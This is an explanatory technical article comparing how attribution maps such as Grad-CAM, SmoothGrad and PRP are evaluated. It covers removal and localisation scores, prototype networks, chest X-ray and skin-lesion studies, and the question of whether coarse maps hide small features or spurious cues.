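By the data processing inequality, a filter that doesn't use the network can't add information about it. Song and colleagues also construct a case in which the filter destroys all the information about the network and the score still improves. Two pixels are each randomly 0 or 1, and the label equals the first. One map marks the pixel that a given model is said to use, so ROAR removes the first pixel for some models and the second for others. A filter turns this into a map that always marks the first pixel. Retrained accuracy is then always at chance, the best possible ROAR score, although the map is the same for every model.

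This shows that a map can get a better ROAR score without being more informative, but blurred maps aren't necessarily worse. If a map contains a broad peak at the throat and random noise everywhere else, averaging neighbouring scores can make the peak easier to find, just as averaging repeated measurements gives a better estimate. Some of the improvement in the 81 comparisons could therefore reflect more informative maps. The two random masks are clearer evidence of bias, because neither has a peak to recover.

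Deletion without retraining may have the opposite bias. Scattered gaps remove little information, but they make an image look nothing like the training photographs, and the 0.5% accuracy that Hooker and colleagues measured shows how badly a network can perform on such images. This bias would help explain why pixel-level methods do well on deletion in the 2021 survey and poorly in ROAR.

*Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024) perturbs pixels adversarially instead of removing them, which leaves no visible holes in the photographs. It ranked SmoothGrad first among 16 kinds of map, whereas ROAR had placed ordinary SmoothGrad below a single gradient. The two studies may have combined the noisy gradients differently, but a method's ranking depends heavily on the test.

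### Localisation scores

Localisation scores remove nothing from the photograph. The Pointing Game looks only at the highest score in each map and counts a hit if it falls inside a box around the object:

Pointing Game = hits / (hits + misses)

The energy-based version uses the whole map and the object's exact outline:

energy score = (sum of scores inside the outline) / (sum of all scores)

Nishankar and colleagues used both in their August 2026 benchmark, a preprint that compares 13 attribution methods on eight networks. The boxes covered 59% of the average photograph, so a map whose peak landed at random would score about 0.6 in the Pointing Game. A random map's energy score would be only 0.18, the average share of the photograph inside the outline. The difference matters most for Grad-CAM:

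| Network | Grad-CAM: Pointing Game | Grad-CAM: energy score | VarGrad: energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.57 |

Grad-CAM's three perfect scores fall to between 0.51 and 0.60 on the energy score, which measures the share of a map's total score that lies inside the object. Grad-CAM's maps, which are made of 32-pixel cells, can peak inside a large central box on every photograph and still put nearly half of their total score outside the object. VarGrad, which works pixel by pixel, equals or beats Grad-CAM's energy score on five of the eight networks. Nishankar and colleagues calculated this score for only six methods,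 none of them based on perturbation.

The energy score also depends on resolution, and the effect would be severe for a small target. Suppose Grad-CAM puts all its score in one cell and the red spot lies exactly at the centre of that cell. After interpolation, the score spreads over an area 64 pixels across, and only about 8% of it falls on the 10-by-10-pixel spot, which is the most that any placement of the spot could give. A pixel-level map that put a tenth of its score on the spot and scattered the rest at random would get a higher energy score.

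### What the other scores in the benchmark measure

Faithfulness correlation hides random sets of pixels and measures how well each set's total attribution predicts the change in the network's output. It showed no significant difference between the methods (p = 0.57). If all the methods were equally good, differences in rank at least this large would arise more than half the time.

The settings explain much of this. Nishankar and colleagues hid 224 pixels at a time, 20 times per photograph. If the pixels are chosen at random, each set includes on average less than half a pixel of a 10-by-10-pixel spot, and about 64% of the sets miss the spot altogether. The correlation was also calculated from only 20 pairs of numbers. With so few pairs, unrelated numbers would give correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.23, close to the 0.22 to 0.25 by which the benchmark's scores varied between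 photographs. Hiding larger connected patches and repeating the test many more times might have revealed differences between the methods, and the researchers limit the preprint's conclusion to the settings they used.

A second faithfulness score, computed by removing 448 pixels per step in order of importance, came closer to distinguishing the methods, but the result was just short of significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.055). Grad-CAM scored 0.23 on ResNet-50 and −0.09 on MaxViT-S.

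Sparseness measures how concentrated a map is, and LIME scored highest, with 0.76 to 0.90. Nishankar and colleagues warn that a coarse grid can also raise the score. LIME can give one superpixel a high value and the rest almost nothing, while a gradient map usually has some noise at every pixel. High sparseness also doesn't mean that a map highlights the right place. Grad-CAM's sparseness was 0.75 on both EfficientViT networks, where it located objects worst, compared with 0.60 on ResNet-50.

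A lack of detail can also raise a map's score for stability, which measures how little the map changes when the photograph changes slightly. On ViT-B/16, attention rollout produced nearly flat maps and was the most stable method.

The ranking of methods on one network only weakly predicts their ranking on another. The average rank correlation between networks was 0.35, and only 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2. The Pointing Game itself may cause part of the disagreement. Eight of the eleven methods that run on ResNet-50 scored at least 0.92, so differences of one or two hundredths determine much of their order.

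The comparison also calls for caution because the networks differ in size as well as design, and the results for methods and scores that involve randomness come from a single seed. The preprint gives the sample as 1,000 photographs, but it may have been smaller. Leaving aside Swin-B and the two networks above it in the table, 53 of the 55 Pointing Game scores for the last five networks are multiples of 0.02, as expected from a sample of 50. With that few photographs, a score of 0.90 would have a standard error of about 0.04. Grad-CAM's fall from 1.00 to about 0.55 is too large to be due to chance even then, but many of the smaller differences could be.

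### Why the object's outline is the wrong target

As with the tests of DAVE, even a perfect localisation score would be little evidence that a map resolves a small feature. A map gets an energy score of 1 whether it highlights only the red spot, only the beak or the whole bird evenly.

A correct map gets a lower score when the network uses the background. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a car on a road. If a network recognises the car partly from the road, a faithful map has to highlight the road, which lowers its score. The low energy scores in the 2026 benchmark are ambiguous for the same reason. When 40% of a map's attribution lies outside the object, the method may have made a mistake or the network may have used the surroundings.

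Marking the throat spot instead of the whole bird would help only if the researchers already knew that the network used the spot. Some tests therefore use images or networks designed so that researchers know in advance which feature drives the decision.

### Tests with a known answer

In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) arranged photographs of different classes in a grid and asked for an explanation of one class at a time. The score is the share of positive attribution that falls in the matching photograph. In a 3 by 3 grid, a map that spread attribution evenly would score 1/9, or 11%. Because an ordinary network might use something in a neighbouring photograph, they also built a version in which the output for each class has no connection to the other photographs, so any attribution outside the matching photograph must be false. Taimeskhanov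 and colleagues used the same principle when they tested Grad-CAM on a VGG-16 with blocked rows.

Rao and colleagues noted that researchers usually apply Grad-CAM to a late layer and gradient methods to the pixels, so a comparison of methods is also a comparison of layers. When they tested the methods at the same layers, several gradient methods came much closer to Grad-CAM. Smoothing the pixel-level maps also improved the scores of some methods considerably. This improvement is real because the correct region is known, but that region is an entire photograph. Smoothing that makes a map highlight the right photograph could also erase the difference between the spot and the beak.

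Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) used smaller targets in *FunnyBirds*, a dataset of computer-generated birds. The 50 classes differ in their beaks, eyes, wings, feet and tails. The researchers can remove one part and redraw the scene behind it without leaving a grey square or a seam. They measure how much the network's output falls when each part is removed, then check whether the attribution map ranks the parts in the same order.

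This is close to the ideal intervention on the red spot. It also tests whether the network used a part, which an outline drawn by a person can't do. The parts range from small eyes to large wings, but they also differ in shape, colour and position, so a worse result for eyes would not show that size was the reason. Because the test adds up the attribution over each part, it can't detect an error within one, such as highlighting the edge of a wing when the network used a mark in the middle.

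In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) trained an ImageNet classifier to give a chosen wrong answer for each of 12 triggers. The triggers were small patches pasted into the photograph, styles applied to the whole image, or natural objects already in it. For the patches, the researchers knew exactly which pixels caused the mistake.

They tested 16 attribution methods on photographs that contained the patches. This made the task easier than it would be in practice, where nobody would know which photographs to examine. The methods still often failed to identify the patch, and most did no better than an edge detector that ignored the network. Occlusion was the main exception. It suits this task well because a planted patch causes the wrong answer by itself, so covering the patch removes the cause. Occlusion would have more difficulty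 finding redundant natural features, like the spot and the wing bar in the earlier example.

None of these three benchmarks varies the size of a feature while keeping everything else the same. The grid test could use more and smaller photographs, but each would still contain a whole object. In *FunnyBirds*, size changes with the type of part, and in the planted-trigger test it changes with the type of trigger. Researchers could test the effect of size directly by planting the same red spot at widths of 5, 10, 20 and 40 pixels, training a separate network to rely on each, and confirming that painting over the spot reverses the decision. They could then measure how often each method's highest score falls on the spot, and how far away it is when it misses. The width at which a method begins to fail would be a practical measure of its resolution for those networks.

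## What mistakes follow when an explanation is coarser than the feature?

An attribution map that is too coarse for a feature usually highlights a larger area around or beside it. People who judge the network by that area may conclude that a bird classifier relies on the background when it relies on the bird, or that a medical classifier did not use a lesion when it did.

### A bird classifier that seemed to use branches

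ProtoPNet and ProtoTree are classifiers that compare parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, describe the process:

1. A CNN turns the photograph into a coarse grid with a vector (a list of numbers) at each position.
2. The classifier compares every vector with a set of reference vectors learned in training, the prototypes.
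3. For each prototype, it keeps only the highest similarity found anywhere on the grid.
4. ProtoPNet computes a weighted sum of these similarities for each class. ProtoTree uses them to find a path through a decision tree.

In ProtoTree, the similarity between a vector z and a prototype r is

s = exp(−‖z − r‖²)

which is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for very different ones. After training, the algorithm replaces each prototype with the most similar vector from any training photograph, so every prototype comes from one position in one real photograph. The explanation then shows two image parts side by side, one from the new photograph and one from the training photograph that it supposedly resembles.

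To draw these parts, the software must map a grid position back to pixels. ProtoPNet enlarges the whole similarity map by interpolation and crops the photograph around the highest 5% of values. ProtoTree sets every position except the best match to zero before enlarging the map. Both methods assume that a vector describes the pixels beneath it. But the vector can depend on a much wider area, called its receptive field, as with the cells of a class activation map. ProtoPNet's code computes the receptive field but never uses it.

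Suppose the best match lies in a cell over a branch, just below the bird's throat. The cell may be responding to the red spot 20 pixels above it, but the explanation will show two pictures of branches. A reader will think the network recognises the species by its perch.

Xu-Darme and colleagues measured how often this happens on CUB-200-2011, a set of photographs of 200 bird species with an outline of each bird. They counted a part as background if less than 5% of it overlapped the bird. They also drew the parts with two finer methods, which trace the similarity score back to individual pixels and keep the top 2%. These were SmoothGrad multiplied by the pixel values, and prototype relevance propagation (PRP), which adds a rule for the similarity layer to relevance propagation.

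| Parts that seemed to show background | Upsampling | SmoothGrad | PRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree, prototypes | 35.4% | 8.7% | 0.5% |
| ProtoTree, test photographs | 51.9% | 14.5% | 0.5% |
| ProtoPNet with ResNet-50, prototypes | 2.1% | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| ProtoPNet with ResNet-50, test photographs | 8.8% | 6.1% | 8.0% |
| ProtoPNet with VGG-19, prototypes | 15.4% | 11.3% | 10.0% |
| ProtoPNet with VGG-19, test photographs | 23.3% | 19.9% | 16.6% |

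With upsampling, ProtoTree seemed to base more than half of its matches in test photographs on the background. With PRP, the share was only one in 200. The difference was much smaller for ProtoPNet, probably because the researchers cropped its photographs to the bird, so even a misplaced part usually landed on some of the bird. Four later prototype networks inherit code from ProtoPNet, and Xu-Darme and colleagues warn that these networks may have the same problem.

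An imprecise explanation can also hide a real bias. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023), a longer version of the paper, cites earlier work in which ProtoPNet's imprecise parts hid the fact that the network had learned to associate a class with an irrelevant artefact (a watermark is a typical example).

### Can the finer method be trusted?

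The fall from 51.9% to 0.5% would mean little if PRP highlighted birds regardless of what the network used. PRP might do this because some forms of relevance propagation can copy outlines from the photograph into the map, and a bird in focus usually has sharper outlines than the background.

Xu-Darme and colleagues therefore ran a deletion test. They blackened the highest-scoring pixels in steps of 0.1% of the image, up to 2%, and measured how much of the similarity remained. The table gives the averages over all steps for ProtoTree on the bird photographs, so lower values are better:

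| Pixels blackened | Prototypes | Test photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by upsampling | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Chosen by SmoothGrad | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Chosen by PRP | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Chosen at random | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Upsampling did little better than choosing pixels at random. PRP clearly found pixels that the similarity depends on, which is good evidence that ProtoTree uses the bird.

It is weaker evidence that ProtoTree ignores the branches. Most of the similarity remained even when PRP chose which pixels to delete. As the researchers deleted more, ProtoTree's average similarity fell below a fifth of its original value only after they had blackened about 7% of the image. That is roughly 3,500 pixels in a 224-by-224-pixel photograph, whereas the part that PRP draws covers about 1,000. The other pixels that contribute to the similarity could include some background. The 5% rule is also lenient,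 because a part that is nine-tenths branch still counts as bird.

The claim that ProtoTree compares branches instead of birds was therefore a false alarm. The branches may still affect the similarity, which researchers could test by replacing the background behind the bird and recomputing the score. PRP also doesn't isolate the smallest features. The part it highlights has about ten times the area of the 10-pixel red spot, so it can show that the network uses the throat but not that it uses the spot.

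### Small lesions in medical images

Medical images allow a different check, because experts can mark where the disease is. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022) compared attribution maps with a human benchmark, which measured how well people locate the same findings. According to Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*, the study tested seven widely used methods. The gap between Grad-CAM and the human benchmark was largest for findings that were small or had complex shapes.

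In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) averaged all the expert markings in their training and validation images and used the result as the map for every test image. They compared this baseline, which ignores the test image, with eight attribution methods and with networks trained directly on the experts' markings: U-Net for outlines of pneumothorax (air around the lung) and RetinaNet for boxes around pneumonia.

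The score was the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the marking, and recall is the share of the marking that the map highlights. The curve plots precision against recall as the threshold for highlighting varies.

| Map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on markings | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| XRAI (best attribution method) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
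| Average of all markings | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad (worst) | 0.024 | 0.160 |

Only XRAI did significantly better than the average map. For pneumothorax, Grad-CAM did not differ significantly from the average map, and four gradient methods did significantly worse. Knowing where the disease usually appears was therefore at least as useful as most of the methods' maps.

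XRAI's success is also hard to interpret. When the researchers randomised all the classifier's weights, XRAI's maps stayed more similar to the original maps than their criterion allowed. Randomising the weights doesn't change the image segments that XRAI uses, so some of its accuracy may come from the X-ray rather than the classifier. However, Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the test after failing the original one, so the result depends on the criterion.

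Arun and colleagues recommend a segmentation or detection network when the aim is to locate the disease. This is sensible for diagnosis, but such a network can't explain the classifier's decisions, because a U-Net may outline a pneumothorax perfectly in an X-ray that the classifier labelled using a different feature.

### Does Grad-CAM get worse as lesions get smaller?

Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, compared methods by lesion size, using 500 skin images from the HAM10000 dataset and a ResNet-18 that separated melanoma from other lesions:

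| Method | Small lesions | Large lesions |
|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.106 | 0.254 |
| Blur IG | 0.096 | 0.096 |
| SmoothGrad with integrated gradients | 0.083 | 0.149 |
| LIME | 0.061 | 0.194 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.046 | 0.171 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.031 | 0.087 |

Grad-CAM's score was almost four times as high on large lesions as on small ones, while Blur IG's was the same on both. Aksoy concludes that Grad-CAM is particularly sensitive to size. But Aksoy's small lesions cover up to about 7% of the image. That is 3,500 pixels at the network's input size, or 35 times the area of the red spot. Aksoy also took Grad-CAM's map from an earlier layer than usual, whose cells are 16 pixels wide. A lesion near the 7% limit would cover about 14 of these cells, so a coarse grid alone can't explain a very low score for it.

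The score may explain much of the difference. It uses intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the highlighted region and the lesion divided by the total area they cover together. Aksoy computed IoU at 19 thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95 and took the area under the resulting curve, so a perfect map would score 0.9.

Consider a map of random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. At threshold τ, it highlights a share 1 − τ of the image. If the lesion covers a share g, the expected overlap gives approximately

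IoU = g(1 − τ) / [g + (1 − τ)(1 − g)]

The area under this curve is about 0.04 for a lesion that covers 5% of the image and 0.17 for one that covers 25%, almost the same as Grad-CAM's two scores. The comparison is rough, because real maps don't spread their values evenly and Aksoy doesn't report the average lesion size in each group. But it shows that a score can rise fourfold with lesion size even when the map contains no information.

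Blur IG's score is constant across lesion sizes, but relative to random numbers it would therefore do well on small lesions and badly on large ones. Aksoy also says that XRAI substantially outperformed every alternative on small lesions, but its lead over Blur IG was only 0.010, with standard deviations of 0.091 and 0.036 across 133 images.

### Why a map misses a small lesion

A map can score low on a small lesion for at least three reasons: the map is too coarse, the scoring rule penalises small targets, or the network didn't use the lesion. Statheros, Wang and Klein (2025) report enough detail in *CLARiTy* to partly separate these causes. Their ViT has a separate class token for each of 14 chest findings, and each token's attention to the image patches provides most of the map for that finding. A further step, adjusted on validation images, turns the map into boxes.

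Two versions, with images 224 and 512 pixels wide, were tested on 493 findings that radiologists had marked with boxes. A finding counted as located if a predicted box and the radiologist's box had an intersection over union of at least 0.5. Of the 74 findings that covered less than 1% of the image, the 224-pixel version missed 70 and the 512-pixel version missed 64. Both versions located about 64% of the findings that covered at least 10%.

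The patch grid is one likely reason. The median box around a nodule (a small, roundish spot in the lung) covered 0.5% of the image. At 224 pixels, that is about 16 by 16 pixels, or one patch. At 512 pixels, it is about 36 pixels wide, or slightly more than two patches. The 512-pixel version matched 9 of the 39 nodules, and the 224-pixel version matched 6.

The two networks differ in more than resolution. The larger one started from the smaller one's trained weights, and its map averages a different number of layers. It was also better at recognising which X-rays contained nodules. Given one X-ray with a nodule and one without, it gave the one with the nodule a higher nodule score 78.5% of the time, compared with 73.9% for the smaller network. So it may have found more nodules partly because it made better use of them.

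The scoring rule also makes small findings harder to match. The next table shows the IoU for square targets of different widths in a 224-pixel image when the predicted box is wrong by half a patch:

| Width of target | Share of image | Right size, but 8 pixels too far to one side | Centred, but 8 pixels too wide on every side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pixels | 0.2% | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| 16 pixels | 0.5% | 0.33 | 0.25 |
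| 32 pixels | 2% | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| 71 pixels | 10% | 0.80 | 0.67 |

A localisation error that barely lowers the IoU for a large finding is enough to make a small one count as a miss. For the red spot, even a box that exactly matched the correct 32-pixel Grad-CAM cell would have an IoU of only 0.1.

Statheros and colleagues also report how many nodules each version matched under less strict rules:

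| Minimum IoU | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224-pixel images | 48.7% | 38.5% | 30.8% | 23.1% | 15.4% |
| 512-pixel images | 66.7% | 66.7% | 56.4% | 38.5% | 23.1% |

The 224-pixel version missed 33 nodules at the strictest threshold, but for 13 of these it had drawn a box with an IoU of at least 0.1. The pattern is more extreme for ThoraX-PriorNet, an earlier system, which matched 58.2% of nodules in 512-pixel images at a threshold of 0.1 but at most 1.3% at 0.5. These systems often find roughly the right place but draw a badly fitting box.

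Some of the looser matches may be due to chance, since the 224-pixel version of CLARiTy drew about two boxes per nodule and extra boxes don't lower the score. Size isn't the only difficulty. For effusion (fluid around the lung), the 224-pixel version's score fell from 79.2% at a threshold of 0.1 to 7.8% at 0.5, although the median effusion box covered 5% of the image. This fits the finding that complex shapes also widen the gap between maps and people.

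Changing the threshold can't show whether the network used the lesion. Statheros and colleagues scored the boxes on every test image, whether or not the network had recognised the finding. If the network had found no evidence of a nodule, a map that left the nodule dark would be correct, but the score would count it as a miss. In the chest X-ray benchmark, Grad-CAM located findings better when the classifier was more confident, which suggests that some misses occurred because the network hadn't detected the lesion. But small lesions probably also make the classifier less confident, so the correlation can't distinguish these misses from those where the map was too coarse to show a lesion the network had used.

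Researchers could better distinguish errors in the attribution map from errors in the classifier by replacing the nodule with nearby lung texture and running the classifier again. If the logit for "nodule" fell sharply but the map had highlighted something else, the map was wrong.

### The right place without the reason

Even a map that highlights exactly the right pixels may not explain the decision. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether attribution maps help people predict a classifier's answers. The study gathered data from 1,150 people online, and about 240 in each of three tasks passed screening.

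Participants saw five images with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, an attribution map for each. They then predicted the classifier's answers for seven new images without maps. They completed three rounds, with new images each time. One group never saw maps, and a control group saw maps of what stands out visually in an image, which don't depend on the classifier.

In the first task, an Inception V1 network had to distinguish huskies from wolves, but had learned to use the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, a network distinguished leaves from two plant families that can't be told apart by overall shape, so participants had to look at details such as the veins and edges. In the third, a ResNet-50 distinguished kit foxes from red foxes in ImageNet photographs. It misclassified half of the animals, so knowing the right species did not help participants predict its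 answers.

The table shows how often people predicted the classifier's answer correctly in the last round:

| Map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Control | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |
| Occlusion | 78.1% | 82.9% | 55.1% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |
| Gradient saliency | 73.3% | 82.4% | 58.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 73.2% | 85.3% | 58.3% |
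| Gradient times input | 67.9% | 79.5% | 62.6% |

Over all three rounds, Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly with huskies and wolves. Gradient saliency, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped significantly with leaves. No method helped significantly with foxes.

The first two results are consistent with the methods' resolution. A coarse map can show that a network is using snow, which covers much of the photograph. The three methods that helped with leaves all score individual pixels, which should make them better at showing veins and edges. But the differences between methods on leaves were small, and Grad-CAM did almost as well.

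The best explanation Colin and colleagues found for the failure with foxes was that the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. Across the tasks, maps were less useful when these regions were more similar, as measured by LPIPS, an automatic score that approximates human judgements of visual similarity. The maps' deletion scores didn't explain the failure, and neither did their complexity, which the researchers estimated from how well each map could be compressed.

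An attribution map can show where a classifier found its evidence without showing what that evidence was. If a map highlights a fox's ears, the important property could be their pointed tips, their narrow bases or the colour of their fur. A finer map would trace the ears more accurately but still wouldn't show which of these mattered.

The explanation is plausible, but three tasks are little evidence for a general relationship. The fox task may also have been harder than the others because the researchers chose two species that the classifier often confused, and its mistakes may not follow a rule that people could learn from 15 examples. With about 30 people per group answering seven questions in each round, each percentage has a standard error of at least 3 points, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit.

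The same limit would apply to the bird photographs if a network told two species apart by whether the throat spot was crimson or orange. A perfect map would outline the spot in every photograph of either species, but people would still have to guess that its colour mattered.

Prototype networks show an example, but this doesn't solve the problem, because two throats shown side by side might match in colour, texture or outline. Xu-Darme and colleagues add that two image parts can be close together in the network's vector space without looking alike to a person.

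People may also like maps that don't help them. Arun and colleagues cite a study in which eye specialists rated Guided Backpropagation highly, despite its known weaknesses. In another study they cite, clinicians who saw saliency maps along with the network's prediction did no better than those who saw only the prediction.

### Cues that nobody is looking for

The most serious consequence of coarse maps may be that they hide small spurious cues. A spurious cue is a pattern that predicts the class in the training images but has nothing to do with the task, such as a watermark that appears mostly in pictures of one class. Chest X-rays usually show a small metal "L" or "R" that a technician placed to mark the patient's left or right side. *MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2026) cites a network that sometimes relied on these markers to detect pneumonia, and others that used them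 to detect COVID-19. A marker can predict disease if, for example, hospitals with different disease rates use different markers.

Attribution maps have revealed some spurious cues. Statheros and colleagues mention a case in which Grad-CAM showed that a CNN associated chest drains with pneumothorax. Doctors insert these tubes to treat the condition, so the network may have been recognising patients who had already been diagnosed. In the husky and wolf task, people who saw the maps got much better at predicting a biased classifier's decisions, without being told about the bias.

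These cues are easier to see than a small letter in a corner, because a chest drain is long and snow can fill most of the background. If a network with a 7 by 7 grid relied on a marker 10 pixels wide, its enlarged Grad-CAM map could highlight an area up to 64 pixels across, including part of the shoulder. Someone who already suspected the marker might notice it in the highlighted area, but anyone else could reasonably assume that the network relied on the shoulder.

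There is little evidence that people can find small, unknown cues with these maps. The planted-patch tests of Casper and colleagues were discouraging, even though every photograph was known to contain a patch. Colin and colleagues describe an experiment with synthetic images in which people tried to identify the attributes that had biased a network. None of the explanations helped, but the explanations were examples of concepts and edited images, not attribution maps.

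MedicalPatchNet makes one part of the search easier by dividing a 512-pixel X-ray into 64 patches, each 64 pixels wide, classifying each patch separately and averaging the logits. As in BagNet, a patch's score depends only on that patch. Wienholt and colleagues report that it classifies almost as well as an ordinary network of the same type, scoring 0.907 against 0.908 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The highest point of its map fell inside the radiologists' outline 48.5% of the time, compared with 37.6% for Grad-CAM on the ordinary network.

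This design would rule out the shoulder in a neighbouring patch as the source of the score, but a 64-pixel patch could still contain both a marker and some of the shoulder. Wienholt and colleagues can smooth the map by averaging over shifted copies of the X-ray, but this doesn't make the patches smaller.

Looking at many images together would make an unknown marker easier to notice. Researchers could collect the highest-scoring patches for pneumonia from hundreds of X-rays, as Brendel and Bethge did for ImageNet classes. If the same letter kept appearing, they could erase it from some X-rays and paste it into others, then check whether the pneumonia score fell in the first group and rose in the second.
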